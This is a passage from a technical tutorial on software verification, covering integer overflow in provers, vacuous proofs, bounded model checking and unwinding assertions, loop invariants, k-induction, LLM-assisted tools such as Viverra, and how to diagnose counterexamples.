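Functions with an `if` statement need one more rule. Suppose the code runs S when c is true and T otherwise. Its weakest precondition is then

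(c ⟹ S wp Q) ∧ (¬c ⟹ T wp Q).

One example is a function that returns −n if n is negative and n otherwise, with the postcondition that the result is zero or more. The rule gives (n < 0 ⟹ −n ≥ 0) ∧ (n ≥ 0 ⟹ n ≥ 0). This fails for n = −2147483648, because −n is one too large for a 32-bit signed integer and wraps around to −2147483648. King reports that groovy-verify finds this input. It is the only failure among 4.3 billion inputs, so random tests would probably miss it.

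### Integers with and without a maximum

A prover that treats integers as unlimited in size accepts the original `mid`. The inequality lo ≤ hi implies 2·lo ≤ lo + hi ≤ 2·hi, and halving each term gives the postcondition. That proof is valid for Python, whose integers grow as needed. It is misleading for Java, whose integers have a fixed size, because the running program does different arithmetic from the proof. Anyone relying on a proof therefore needs to know which kind of integer the prover used.

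| Tool | Language | Integers in the proof | Result for the original `mid` |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | C | Fixed width; signed overflow is an error by default since version 6 | Rejected |
| Kani | Rust | Fixed width; any overflow is an error by default | Rejected |
| Dafny | Dafny | Unlimited for the type `int` | Accepted |
| CrossHair | Python | Unlimited, as in Python | No counterexample |
| groovy-verify | Groovy | Unlimited by default; 32-bit overflow check on request | Accepted by default, rejected with the check |

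The Dafny language has a built-in prover. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives a Dafny binary search that contains the original midpoint line, and Dafny accepts that the search never reads outside the array. According to CrossHair's *The Details*, CrossHair executes the Python function on symbolic arguments, so Python's rules are the right ones to apply.

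By default, groovy-verify doesn't check for integer overflow, even though Groovy's `int` has 32 bits at run time. It checks only if the programmer adds the annotation `@CheckOverflow`. King acknowledges this limit, but a programmer who doesn't know about it could still get a successful proof for the function that broke Java's library.

With their checks on, CBMC, Kani and groovy-verify treat the overflow itself as an error, whatever the function returns. This is the right policy for signed integers in C, because the C standard doesn't define what happens when they overflow. SEI, which publishes coding rules for C, notes that the GCC compiler may assume such overflows never happen, unless the programmer selects an option that makes them wrap around or stop the program.

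In Java the same policy can reject correct code. Another of Bloch's repairs is `(lo + hi) >>> 1`, which lets the sum wrap around and then shifts its bits one place right, filling the gap with a zero. This turns a wrapped, negative sum into the correct midpoint. The addition overflows for about half of the allowed pairs, but the postcondition holds for every pair.

Contracts can overflow too. The postcondition of `share` includes `total < (each + 1) * people`. With 32-bit integers, if `total` is 2147483647 and `people` is 1, `each + 1` overflows even though `share` returns the right amount. AdaCore's *Overflow Modes* gives a similar example for the prover GNATprove, in which a precondition is meant to ensure that X + Y fits its type. Evaluating the precondition overflows when the sum doesn't fit. GNATprove can instead treat integers in contracts as having no maximum, so programmers can write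 the conditions as they would in mathematics.

### Checking a call through its contract

Binary search calls `mid` and then reads the array at the position it returns:

```java
int m = mid(lo, hi);
int x = a[m];
```

A prover can handle a call to `mid` by copying its body into the caller or by using only its contract. To use the contract, the prover checks that the precondition holds at the call, gives `m` an arbitrary value, and assumes that this value satisfies the postcondition. If `mid` could change other data, the prover would also have to discard its earlier facts about that data.

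Tomb and Joshi give the rules for these steps in terms of two commands. Without the labels that they add for tracking, the rules are

- (assert A) wp Q = A ∧ Q;
- (assume A) wp Q = A ⟹ Q.

For the two lines above, the prover therefore has to show, for every value of m, that

0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ∧ (lo ≤ m ≤ hi ⟹ 0 ≤ m < length).

Both parts of the precondition hold if the caller has established that 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi < length. A search of an empty array starts with lo = 0 and hi = −1, which breaks the precondition, so the prover reports a bug in the caller. Bloch's binary search avoids this by testing `low <= high` before it computes the midpoint.

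Using a called function's contract in place of its body can save a lot of time. Delmas and colleagues describe a function in Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor, that calls another to compute a greatest common divisor. Doing this cut the time to verify the caller from hours to seconds. But their contract for the divisor function guarantees only a positive result, so the prover could not use it to prove any property of a caller that depends on the result dividing both inputs.

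The method is only sound if the called function meets its contract. Kani's *Function Contracts* specifies that Kani must have a proof for each contract it uses this way, and by default the proof must succeed first. For library functions, which often have no proof, groovy-verify uses contracts that its developers wrote and trust, and it can list the ones a proof relied on. One of these trusted contracts describes Java's `indexOf`, which returns −1 when it doesn't find the item. If a function uses that result as a position without checking it, groovy-verify reports −1 as a possible value.

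### Proofs that succeed because no input is allowed

Suppose somebody adds hi < lo to the precondition of `mid` by mistake, so that it reads 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ∧ hi < lo. No pair (lo, hi) satisfies this precondition, so no pair can satisfy it and break the postcondition. The solver therefore returns `unsat` for the faulty body, the repaired one, and a body that always returns −7.

Certora's *Vacuity*, part of the manual for a prover of blockchain programs, warns that by default the prover marks a rule as verified when no input can satisfy the rule's assumptions. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives an example that requires both x > 2 and x < 1 and then claims that a function returns 2. No x meets both conditions, so the claim passes whatever the function does.

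One simple check for this is to have the solver look for a single allowed input. In the SMT-LIB text for `mid`, deleting the line that begins `(assert (not` leaves only the precondition. If the solver returns `sat`, it can also provide an example, such as lo = 0 and hi = 0. If it returns `unsat`, no input satisfies the precondition, so the proof establishes nothing about how `mid` behaves.

Checking that the precondition allows at least one input is not enough, however. A precondition that allows only lo = hi = 0 would pass this check, and the prover would then accept the original `mid`, which is correct for that pair. Evaluating the precondition on known valid inputs, as in the test of the contract, also catches this mistake.

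Contradictions can also arise after the function has started. Dafny (2023) shows a search function `Find` that has a contract but no body yet. Its contract requires the returned position to be strictly between `start` and `end`. A caller searches for 43 in the sequence 42, 43 and passes 0 and 1 as the limits. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the assumed postcondition is false. Dafny then proves that the element at the returned position is 42. The caller has no precondition, so checking that an allowed input exists would not reveal the problem.

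To detect contradictory assumptions, the prover has to check whether any execution can reach the end of the function. In *WP*, a post to a mailing list for the Frama-C tools for C programs, Moy (2018) quotes a method from David Cok. The programmer adds an unprovable claim, such as "false is true", at the end of the function. If the prover proves it, the assumptions up to that point contradict each other. Cok noted that OpenJML, a prover for Java, automatically runs this kind of check whenever a proof succeeds.

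Tomb and Joshi use a method in Dafny that takes less computation. When a solver returns `unsat`, it can often list the parts of the formula that it used. If the negated goal isn't on the list, the solver reached a contradiction from the assumptions alone, and Dafny prints a warning. On one project, this method gave 78 warnings, including some about unnecessary assumptions, while inserting false claims throughout the code gave 2,897. In another project, 69 warnings came from a contradiction in Dafny's own background axioms, which its developers have since fixed. A fault in the tool can therefore make a proof vacuous even when the author is careful. The method can miss vacuous proofs, because the solver's list may include parts that the proof didn't need. Some warnings are harmless, since programmers sometimes prove things by contradiction on purpose.

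### What solvers handle well and what defeats them

The formula for `mid` is easy because it uses only addition, comparison and division by a constant. With unlimited integers, this is linear arithmetic, in which a formula may multiply an unknown by a constant but not by another unknown. Division by 2 fits because, for a sum s ≥ 0, the solver can introduce a whole number q with 2q ≤ s < 2q + 2 and use q as the result. Algorithms exist that decide every formula of linear arithmetic, although large formulas can still take a long time.

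For fixed-width integers, a solver can treat each bit as a true-or-false unknown and describe the arithmetic as a circuit. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes roughly one small circuit per bit. Multiplying them combines each bit of one number with each bit of the other, which makes 1,024 combinations, or 4,096 for 64-bit numbers. The search is finite, but it may take far too long. Division by an unknown is hard for similar reasons, because the solver has to find a quotient that gives back the original number when multiplied by the divisor.

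Delmas and colleagues met this limit with their greatest common divisor function. The natural postcondition is that the result divides both inputs. Z3 could not complete the necessary reasoning about remainders of unknown 64-bit numbers, so they proved only that the result is positive. All 202 checks then passed in 0.54 seconds, but this contract is much weaker, since a function that always returns 1 would also satisfy it.

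Formulas that multiply unknowns are still difficult for solvers when the integers are treated as unlimited. Solvers rely on methods that work only in some cases, and a small edit may turn a quick proof into an `unknown`. A Dafny manual page lists an option that makes Z3 use fewer facts about multiplication and division. The programmer then has to do more of the proof by hand, but the results tend to be more predictable.

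Strings are hard for a solver because they have no fixed length. The solver can't reduce them to a known number of bits, and conditions on their length require it to reason about arithmetic and the strings' contents together. Solvers can often handle simple operations. For example, groovy-verify can reason about joining strings and whether one contains another. Support elsewhere is less mature, and the CBMC manual page still lists its special method for strings as experimental.

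Groovy-verify also leaves out loops over floating-point numbers and linked data structures such as trees. It reports such code as "skipped", and the contract can still serve as a runtime check. A successful proof also assumes that the function runs alone. King gives the example of a counter that adds one only if its value is below 1. The prover correctly proves that one thread can never raise it above 1. But two threads can both read 0 and then both add one, and in a stress test the counter reached 2 about five times in seven billion runs.

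Hash functions are hard for a solver because they are designed to mix their input. In a good one, changing a single input bit changes about half of the output. If a counterexample needs an input with a particular hash, the solver has to run the function backwards, which cryptographic hash functions are designed to make infeasible. The prover can often avoid this problem by replacing the hash function with a contract that guarantees only equal results for equal inputs. This is enough to prove that two lookups with the same key start in the same place in a table, but not that two different keys get different hashes, which is false for most hash functions anyway.

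## Setting bounds for loops, arrays and search time

The midpoint function needed no bound because it has no loop. The number of passes through a loop often depends on the input, so a prover must either limit the passes or find a proof that holds for any number of passes.

### From a loop to a formula

The following C function should return the largest of the n numbers in an array, but it sets the initial maximum to 0 instead of to the first element.

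```c
int max(const int a[], int n) {
    int m = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (a[i] > m) m = a[i];
    return m;
}
```

The contract is the one from the earlier array example: n is at least 1, no element exceeds the result and some element equals it. To check the function on arrays of at most four elements, a bounded model checker such as CBMC unwinds the loop, which means that it replaces the loop with four copies of its body. Each copy sits inside an `if` statement, so shorter arrays skip the copies they don't need:

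```c
int m = 0;
if (0 < n) {
    if (a[0] > m) m = a[0];
    if (1 < n) {
        if (a[1] > m) m = a[1];
        if (2 < n) {
            if (a[2] > m) m = a[2];
            if (3 < n) {
                if (a[3] > m) m = a[3];
            }
        }
    }
}
```

The prover can now translate the code as it translated `mid`, with names for the values of `m` from m₀ before the first copy to m₄ after the last. If ite(c, x, y) stands for "x if c is true, otherwise y", the formula is

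```
1 ≤ n ≤ 4
∧ m₀ = 0
∧ m₁ = ite(0 < n ∧ a₀ > m₀, a₀, m₀)
∧ m₂ = ite(1 < n ∧ a₁ > m₁, a₁, m₁)
∧ m₃ = ite(2 < n ∧ a₂ > m₂, a₂, m₂)
∧ m₄ = ite(3 < n ∧ a₃ > m₃, a₃, m₃)
∧ ¬Q
```

Here Q is the postcondition, written out for the four positions (∨ means "or"):

```
Q = (0 < n ⟹ a₀ ≤ m₄) ∧ (1 < n ⟹ a₁ ≤ m₄)
  ∧ (2 < n ⟹ a₂ ≤ m₄) ∧ (3 < n ⟹ a₃ ≤ m₄)
  ∧ ((0 < n ∧ a₀ = m₄) ∨ (1 < n ∧ a₁ = m₄)
   ∨ (2 < n ∧ a₂ = m₄) ∨ (3 < n ∧ a₃ = m₄))
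```

One solution is n = 1 and a₀ = −1, which is the array [−1]. Since −1 is not greater than 0, `m` stays at 0 and the function returns 0. No element exceeds 0, but none equals it, so the postcondition fails. Every array of only negative numbers is a counterexample, and a solver may return any of them. A test suite of prices or ages would not include such an array.

### Why the solver doesn't have to list the arrays

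An array of four 32-bit numbers has 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ such arrays, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, far too many to test. The formula represents the elements as unknowns, so it doesn't have to list the arrays. According to course slides from HASLab, a Portuguese software laboratory, CBMC then turns the equations into formulas over single bits and gives them to a solver, which looks for bit values that satisfy them.

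The solver sets some bits, works out what follows and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It also records the cause, which rules out every array that shares it. Suppose the solver is checking a corrected function and tries to make a₂ larger than the result. If a₂ exceeds m₂, then m₃ = a₂; otherwise m₃ = m₂, which is at least a₂. Either way m₃ ≥ a₂, and the last copy can't lower the value. These two cases cover all values of a₂. A real solver works with bits and needs more steps, but it can still rule out huge numbers of arrays at once.

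The bound restricts the length of the array and not its contents. Delmas and colleagues give an example where this mattered, from s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of a network protocol. A function that calculates how much data fits into a packet was wrong near the point where a length field grows from one byte to two. A fuzzer, which generates test inputs and favours those that reach new code, found no failure in 16,777,216 runs, while Kani found one in 20 seconds.

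### The unwinding assertion

The formula for `max` includes n ≤ 4, but the contract requires only n ≥ 1. If someone leaves out the extra limit and still asks for four copies of the loop body, an array of five elements would need another pass. The prover can handle that in two ways.

The prover can add an unwinding assertion after the last copy of the loop body to check that the loop condition is now false. Here the assertion is ¬(4 < n). The solver finds that it fails for n = 5, so the prover reports that the bound is too small. Alternatively, the prover can discard every run that is still in the loop. DePaul University's course notes *CBMC Algorithm* show unwound code that does this with `assume(false)` after the last copy. The prover may then report success without having considered any array of five elements.

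A bound that is too small can leave nothing to check. In an example from Diffblue's *CProver manual*, a loop runs 10,000 times before the program reaches an assertion that is always false. With a small bound, no run gets past the loop, so CBMC never evaluates that assertion. Without an unwinding assertion, the check would pass vacuously. CBMC also has an option that lets runs leave the loop early and continue. This makes the false assertion reachable, but it can produce counterexamples that could never occur in the real program.

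Certora's prover has an "optimistic" mode that ignores runs needing more loop iterations than the bound allows. Certora's *Loop Unrolling* calls this mode unsound, because it can miss counterexamples, but useful in practice. It's a reasonable choice for finding bugs quickly, as long as nobody reports the result as a proof for all inputs.

When an unwinding assertion holds, it also proves that the loop ends. *CBMC: The C Bounded Model Checker* (2023) demonstrates this with a binary search, using an unwinding limit of 6. CBMC proves that the search stays inside the array and that the loop needs no more unwinding. With any lower limit, the unwinding assertion fails. If every loop passes this check, the result is total correctness for the inputs covered.

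Loop limits are easy to get wrong by one. CBMC's limit counts how often the program tests the loop condition, and a loop tests its condition once more than it runs its body, so four passes through the body need a limit of 5. *What is loop unwinding?*, a page of CBMC advice, suggests defining a single constant, say `LENGTH`. The programmer assumes that the array is shorter than `LENGTH` and uses the same constant as the loop limit. Changing the constant then changes both limits.

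### A fault just outside the bound

The next function counts the positive numbers in an array. Its counter is an `unsigned char`, which has 8 bits on ordinary machines and holds values from 0 to 255.

```c
int count_positive(const int a[], int n) {
    unsigned char c = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (a[i] > 0) c++;
    return c;
}
```

The postcondition is that the result equals the number of positive elements. This holds for all arrays of up to 255 elements, so every bounded proof up to that size correctly succeeds. With 256 positive elements, the counter wraps from 255 to 0, and the function returns 0.

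CBMC's check for signed overflow doesn't catch this wrap-around, because C defines it for unsigned types. In Rust, Kani would report the same addition as an error, but only if the bound let it reach the 256th increment. Random tests are also unlikely to catch it, because at a length of 256 only an array of all positive numbers fails, and the chance of generating one is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

If the person who sets up the check assumes n ≤ 255, the unwinding assertion holds because no allowed array needs a 256th pass. The assertion can detect loops that run too long on allowed inputs, but it can't detect that the assumption excludes longer arrays.

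Anyone choosing a bound should look in the code for capacities, such as the width of a counter or the length of a buffer, and try to set the bound just past them. For the 8-bit counter here, that means 256 copies of the loop body, which may be too slow. An alternative is to shrink the counter. With a 2-bit counter, which holds 0 to 3, the function fails on four positive elements. This counterexample is for an altered program, so the next step is to run the original on 256 positive numbers. A pass on the altered program wouldn't prove the original correct.

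### Limits on passes, sizes, paths and seconds

Tools limit their search in different ways, and a report of a successful check should name the limit.

| Limit | Example | What a successful check covers |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through a loop | CBMC, ESBMC (another C prover) and Kani | Inputs on which no loop exceeds its limit |
| Size of the input | An assumption such as n ≤ 4 | All inputs up to that size, if the loop limits are high enough |
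| Paths or seconds | CrossHair | Only the paths that the search finished |

The same limit on loop passes can cover very different input sizes. Five passes cover arrays of up to five elements in `max`, but up to 31 in a binary search, because each pass at least halves the part still to search. Delmas and colleagues report that Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor needs at most 93 passes for any pair of 64-bit numbers. A limit of 94 therefore covers every input, but their bounded check didn't finish within an hour.

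Limits also multiply when loops are nested, so five passes of each make 25 copies of the inner body. *Loop unwinding*, a page of CBMC instructions, explains that CBMC can set a separate limit for each loop. A programmer can then give a long inner loop the passes it needs without unwinding every other loop as far. CBMC can also limit the number of instructions on a path, which helps when loop limits produce formulas of unpredictable size.

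A limit on input size is the easiest bound to understand, because a caller can check whether an array has, for example, more than four elements. *A case study in formal verification of a Java program* (2018) describes bounded model checking with limits on loop passes and array sizes, and compares the result to testing all inputs up to some size.

Limits on paths or seconds are harder to interpret. A path is one sequence of decisions through the code. In the faulty `max`, each comparison can go either way, so arrays of one to four elements have 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 paths. The 25 paths that counted as encouraging evidence in the earlier CrossHair experiment would not exhaust even this small function. CBMC doesn't follow the paths one by one, because each `ite` in the formula covers both outcomes of a comparison. With a limit in seconds, coverage also depends on the machine's speed, and the programmer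 may not know which inputs the search missed.

Time limits can also affect the other bounds. In Hifitime, a Rust library for calculating with times, 57 of 158 automatically generated Kani checks exceeded 60 seconds. Delmas and colleagues traced this to a single loop, which Kani had to unwind again for every caller of the function containing it. Replacing that function with its contract let each caller's check finish in under a second instead of timing out at 90 seconds.

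Shivaji, Havelund and colleagues describe a riskier response in *LLM-Assisted Translation and Bounded Model Checking of Python Code*. A language model translates Python into C, representing lists as arrays of bounded size, and ESBMC checks the result. When ESBMC runs out of time, the model may write simpler C code or restrict the inputs further, so a later success may cover fewer inputs than the first attempt would have. Because the translation may also contain errors, Shivaji and colleagues call their method bug hunting and do not claim to prove anything about the Python program.

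Developers commonly limit what the prover checks. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, examined 2,005 CBMC and Kani checks from 24 open-source projects. Of these, 54% set loop bounds and 63% restricted the inputs with preconditions. Almost all the checks (97.2%) finished within the researchers' resource limits.

### Do most faults show on small inputs?

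People who use small bounds usually rely on the small scope hypothesis, which the computer scientist Daniel Jackson proposed in the 1990s. The hypothesis is that most faults show up on some small input, so checking all small inputs would find most faults.

*Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) gives the example of a five-line function that deletes an item from a list. It would be very strange if the function worked for every list size up to 1007 and failed at 1008. The paper partly explains why, for programs that do essentially the same thing on a smaller version of their input. If every large failing input can have a part removed and still fail, some small input must fail too.

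The faulty `max` fits this explanation. It fails exactly when all elements are negative, so a failing array can be reduced one element at a time to a single negative number, and `max` still fails on it. The argument doesn't hold for `count_positive`, because removing one element from an array of 256 positive numbers makes the result correct.

For some problems, a theorem can replace the hypothesis. In *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy*, Momtahan derives a threshold size for certain formulas in Alloy, a specification language whose analyser searches for counterexamples up to a chosen size. If one of these formulas has no counterexample at the threshold, it has none at all. Such a threshold cannot be computed for every Alloy formula, because the language is undecidable.

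In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether small bounds are enough to find real defects. They reintroduced 89 known memory-safety defects, such as reads outside an array, into four operating systems for embedded devices and ran CBMC on the affected code. CBMC found 66 of the defects with the original bounds and another eight with larger ones. It missed ten others because it ran out of memory.

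Of the 74 defects that CBMC found, 89% needed no larger bound. This supports the hypothesis, but people had already discovered and published these defects, so the sample may favour faults that are easy to trigger. They were also memory errors, and the pattern may differ for defects that produce wrong results.

How Amusuo and colleagues chose their bounds helps explain the exceptions. They started every loop at a limit of 1 and raised it where the low limit kept CBMC from reaching some line of code. But a loop can run all of its lines long before it fails. A loop that copies text into a 32-byte buffer runs every line on the first pass and overruns the buffer on the 33rd. In `count_positive`, an array with one positive number is enough to reach every line. The checks that Kolyakov and colleagues collected had a median coverage of 98% within their scope, which is good evidence that they reach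 the code but poor evidence that their bounds are large enough.

### Viverra and the reduced program

Viverra is a tool in which a language model writes a C program together with assertions about it, and provers then check the assertions. Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *VIVERRA*, used GPT-5.1 and a limit of five passes per loop. The process has six steps:

1. The model reads the task description and lists properties that the program should have.
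2. It writes the program, avoiding recursion and giving every loop a fixed maximum.
3. It inserts the properties as assertions, mainly preconditions at the start of functions and postconditions before they return.
4. It lowers the constants that control the loops, so that no loop runs more than five times.
5. CBMC and ESBMC check the assertions in the reduced program, with up to 60 seconds per solver for each assertion.
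6. The model turns the assertions that passed into comments, and Viverra puts them into the program from step 2.

In step 5, Viverra first checks each assertion on its own. If that check fails or times out, Viverra checks the assertion again, assuming that all earlier ones are true. The order follows the calls in the program, so Viverra can use a called function's postconditions when it checks what the caller does next. Each accepted assertion is therefore verified either unconditionally or on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

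Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about these results. Let P be the program that the provers check and k the limit on loop passes.

- Theorem 1: an assertion that passed alone is true on every run of P with at most k passes through each loop. An assertion that passed under a set S of earlier assertions is true on every such run on which all of S are true.
- Theorem 2: the set S can be replaced by a smaller one. Each condition in S that passed alone drops out. Each condition that itself passed under conditions gives way to those conditions, and so on, until only assertions that never passed remain.

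Suppose the first assertion passed alone, the second ran out of time, and the third passed with the first two assumed. By Theorem 2, the third then depends only on the second. If the second had also passed alone, the third would need no conditions.

P is the reduced program from step 4, but the user receives the program from step 2. In the bubble sort task, for example, the program must sort up to 100 numbers, but the provers check a version whose loops run at most five times. If a generated program contained `count_positive` with a maximum of 300 elements, the reduced version would be correct but the delivered one would not. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction may remove runs of the original program, so a property can hold in the reduced program and fail in the original.

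The unwinding assertion would fail on the original program, because the loops can run more than five times, but it passes once the constants are lowered, so it can't reveal the gap. The comments include the limit, for example `[k=5]`, but a reader could easily think the provers checked the first five passes of the code on the screen.

The facts carry over to the delivered program for small inputs if both versions behave the same way on those inputs. That is plausible when the constant only sets a maximum size, but less certain when the program also calculates with it, for example to choose a position in a table. The model makes the reduction, and Wu and colleagues describe no check beyond compiling the code that the rest of the program stays the same. One of their tasks asks for a simulation that runs forever, so any version with at most five passes has to differ from the program the user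 wanted.

### When a condition is false

A second weakness is that Viverra keeps an assertion as a possible condition even after a prover has found a counterexample to it. It is unclear what a result is worth if it depends on such a condition.

A program might call the faulty `max` and then search the array for the value it returned. Assertion A is that some element equals the result, and assertion B is that the search finds a position. Both fail on [−1], but if the prover assumes A, then B passes. That result is correct for arrays with at least one element that is zero or more. It doesn't cover arrays containing only negative numbers, which are the ones on which the program fails.

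The result can also be worthless. Suppose the model writes the assertion `m < 0` after the loop in the faulty `max`. This assertion is false on every run because `m` starts at 0 and never decreases. When the prover assumes it, every run that reaches it is discarded, so any later assertion passes, even `1 = 2`. Viverra's procedure would accept `1 = 2` as conditionally verified. Theorem 1 is still correct, because no run satisfies the condition, but the proof is vacuous.

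Viverra's comments list the conditions of each conditional fact, so a careful reader can look them up. Wu and colleagues showed only unconditional facts in their user study. As with other vacuous proofs, the prover can check whether a fact is vacuous by searching for one run that reaches the assertion and satisfies all of its conditions.

A condition that fails may still be true. In one task, base addition, many assertions failed because a prover had approximated some operations too loosely, producing false counterexamples. Someone should therefore run the program on the counterexample to see whether it is real. If it is, the program or the assertion needs repair, and Viverra has to check the later assertions again. If it isn't, the condition is still unproven, and a fact that depends on it has the same standing as one whose condition timed out.

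### Removing the bound with a loop invariant

A loop invariant lets the prover cover any number of passes without unwinding them. The corrected maximum function starts with the first element and reads the rest:

```c
int max(const int a[], int n) {
    int m = a[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        if (a[i] > m) m = a[i];
    return m;
}
```

The invariant describes the situation each time the program tests i < n. It has three parts:

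- 1 ≤ i ≤ n;
- a[j] ≤ m for every position j from 0 to i − 1;
- a[j] = m for some position j from 0 to i − 1.

The proof needs three steps.

1. **Start.** At first i = 1 and m = a[0]. The precondition gives n ≥ 1, and the only element read so far equals m. All three parts are true.
2. **One pass.** Assume that the invariant is true and i < n. If a[i] > m, the new m is a[i]. It exceeds the old m and therefore every earlier element, and it equals the element at position i. If a[i] ≤ m, then m stays the same, so it is still at least as large as every element read and still equals one of them. Adding 1 to i keeps i ≤ n, because i was less than n.
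3. **End.** The loop stops when i < n is false. Together with i ≤ n this gives i = n, so the second and third parts now describe the whole array. They are the postcondition.

These steps establish partial correctness for every length n can represent. The loop also ends, because n − i shrinks by 1 on each pass and never drops below 0. The same invariant would expose the original mistake. The faulty version starts with m = 0 and i = 0 and has read no elements yet, so none can equal m. Changing the first part to allow i = 0 doesn't fix this, because the third part is still false at the start.

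The invariant also has to be strong enough to prove the postcondition, and without its third part the proof fails. For the array [−1], the prover could return a counterexample with m = 7, which is at least as large as every element but equals none of them. This counterexample is spurious, because the corrected function never returns 7 for this array. It arises because the prover uses only the invariant to reason about what the loop did, and the weaker invariant allows m = 7.

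Language models can suggest loop invariants, and a wrong suggestion does no harm if a prover checks it first. Pirzada, Bhayat and colleagues (2024) had a model propose invariants for C programs in *LLM-Generated Invariants for Bounded Model Checking Without Loop Unrolling*. The theorem prover Vampire checked whether each invariant was true before the loop started and whether each iteration preserved it. ESBMC then replaced the loop with the invariants that passed.

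Some invariants can be proved only after others. In one example from Pirzada and colleagues, i and j start at 0, and each pass adds 1 to i and then adds the new i to j. Proving that j ≥ i stays true requires j ≥ 0, which follows from j ≥ i only if i ≥ 0 is already established. Pirzada and colleagues therefore reran Vampire on the remaining suggestions after each success, until it could prove no more. With this method, ESBMC verified programs that two other leading verifiers could not.

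### k-induction

k-induction sometimes removes the bound without a new invariant. The prover first checks that a property is true on the first k tests of the loop condition, as in a bounded proof. Then it considers an arbitrary point in the loop and shows that if the property is true k times in a row, it is also true the next time. The two steps together cover every pass. With k = 1 this is the ordinary argument for an invariant.

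Suppose three variables a, b and c start as 1, 2 and 3. On each pass, a takes the value of b, b takes the value of c, and c takes the old value of a. The claim is that a and b always differ. Assuming only a ≠ b isn't enough to prove it, because after the next pass a and b hold the old values of b and c, which might be equal. With k = 3, the prover can assume the claim holds at three tests in a row, which means that a ≠ b, b ≠ c and c ≠ a at the first of them. The fourth test needs a ≠ b again, so the proof succeeds.

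A larger k means more copies of the loop body and a harder formula, and for some loops, such as the one in `max`, no k is enough to prove the postcondition. At an arbitrary point in a long array, an element that the loop has already read might be larger than m. The loop never reads that element again, so the next k passes don't correct the error. No real run reaches this state, but the prover can't rule it out without an invariant, which the programmer still has to supply.

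### Loop contracts in Kani

In Kani, programmers write invariants next to the loop in a loop contract, which can also list the variables that the loop changes and give a number that decreases on every pass. Kani checks the invariant at the start, gives the changed variables arbitrary values that satisfy it, and runs the body once more to check that the invariant is still true. The formula contains the loop body exactly twice, however many times the loop runs.

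Loop contracts can greatly reduce checking time. For a loop of at most 19 passes in Hifitime, Delmas and colleagues report 91.8 seconds with unwinding and 0.2 seconds with a loop contract. A loop contract also let Kani check their greatest common divisor function, with its weak postcondition, in under a second. The invariant for that function is much harder to find than the one for `max`. It states that a number divides both original inputs exactly when it divides both current values.

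Kani's default solver writes out a statement about "every element" once for each position, so the range must be a constant, and Kani warns when it exceeds 1,000 values. The invariant for `max` ranges up to `i`, which changes as the program runs, so the programmer has to select an SMT solver such as Z3, which may fail to find the proof.

To prove that a loop ends, Kani needs the contract to name a number that decreases with each iteration. Otherwise, it issues a warning and proves only partial correctness. The number must be a simple integer expression that never drops below zero. For `max`, n − i is enough. Kani can also prove a recursive function's contract by assuming that the contract holds for the inner call, but it doesn't check that the recursion ends.

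## Deciding what a counterexample means and what to repair

A counterexample shows that the code, the contract and the prover's assumptions about other functions are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. Somebody has to find the cause before changing anything, because several edits will make the counterexample disappear, and some of them leave the bug in the program.

### Four causes and how to tell them apart

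| Cause | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong code | Run the real function on the input. The result is not what the request asks for. | Change the code |
| Wrong contract | Run the real function on the input. The result is what the request asks for. | Change the contract, if the person who made the request agrees |
| Unrealistic stub | Put the real function in place of the stub, keep the input and check again. The failure disappears. | Strengthen the stub's postcondition and prove that the real function meets it |
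| Input that no caller can supply | Ask the prover whether any caller can pass this input. None can. | Strengthen the precondition and check it at every call |

Running the function on the counterexample is the quickest way to tell whether the code or the contract is wrong. The faulty `max` returns 0 for the array [−1], whose largest element is −1, so the code is wrong. If the postcondition also required a result of zero or more, a correct `max` would fail on the same array, and the contract would be wrong. The prover can't distinguish these cases because it compares the code only with the contract, so a person has to compare the result with the original request.

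*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel et al., 2025) describes a wrong contract that a language model found in Atmosphere, an operating system written in Rust. The contract belonged to a lemma, a function that exists only to support proofs. The lemma's postcondition was that once the first element of a non-empty sequence is removed, the sequence no longer contains that value. After several failed proof attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified [1, 1] as a counterexample and proposed restricting the lemma to sequences without duplicates. The model flagged five lemmas in the same file, and human experts confirmed that all five needed changes.

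The contract of the greatest common divisor function from the earlier examples guarantees only a positive result, so a stub that follows it can return unrealistic values. Suppose a caller divides a by the result g, and the caller's postcondition is (a / g) · g = a. For the inputs 4 and 6, the stub may return 3. Then 4 / 3 rounds down to 1, and 1 · 3 is not 4, so the postcondition fails. The real function returns 2, and the postcondition holds. The obvious repair is to strengthen the function's postcondition, but Z3 could not prove the stronger version, so the programmer may have to give the prover the function's body instead and accept a smaller bound.

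*Explaining Counterexamples with Giant-Step Assertion Checking* (2021) describes an automatic way to tell wrong code from weak contracts. The tool runs the program on the counterexample twice, first normally and then with giant-step execution, which treats each call or loop as a single step that can produce any result its contract or invariant allows. If the normal execution passes and the giant-step execution fails, a contract or invariant is too weak. This happens with the corrected `max` when its invariant is incomplete. On [−1], normal execution correctly returns −1, but a giant step over the loop can produce 7.

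*Your Proof Fails?* (2015) orders its checks similarly for C programs. Its method first generates tests to find an input on which the code breaks its contract, and only then looks for a weak contract in a called function. If neither search finds anything, the code may be correct but too hard for the prover to verify.

### Finding a missing precondition in the callers

Code written without contracts often depends on conditions that only its callers enforce. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, present BMC-Agent, a tool for such code. Language models propose the contracts, and a bounded model checker, usually CBMC, checks them. The running example is a function adapted from VibeOS, an operating system that its developer wrote with a lot of help from a language model. The function combines four bytes into one 32-bit number. An equivalent version is:

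```c
uint32_t read_u32(const uint8_t *p) {
    uint32_t r = p[0];
    r |= (uint32_t)p[1] << 8;
    r |= (uint32_t)p[2] << 16;
    r |= (uint32_t)p[3] << 24;
    return r;
}
```

The function never checks that four bytes exist at the address `p`. BMC-Agent works out the missing condition in five steps:

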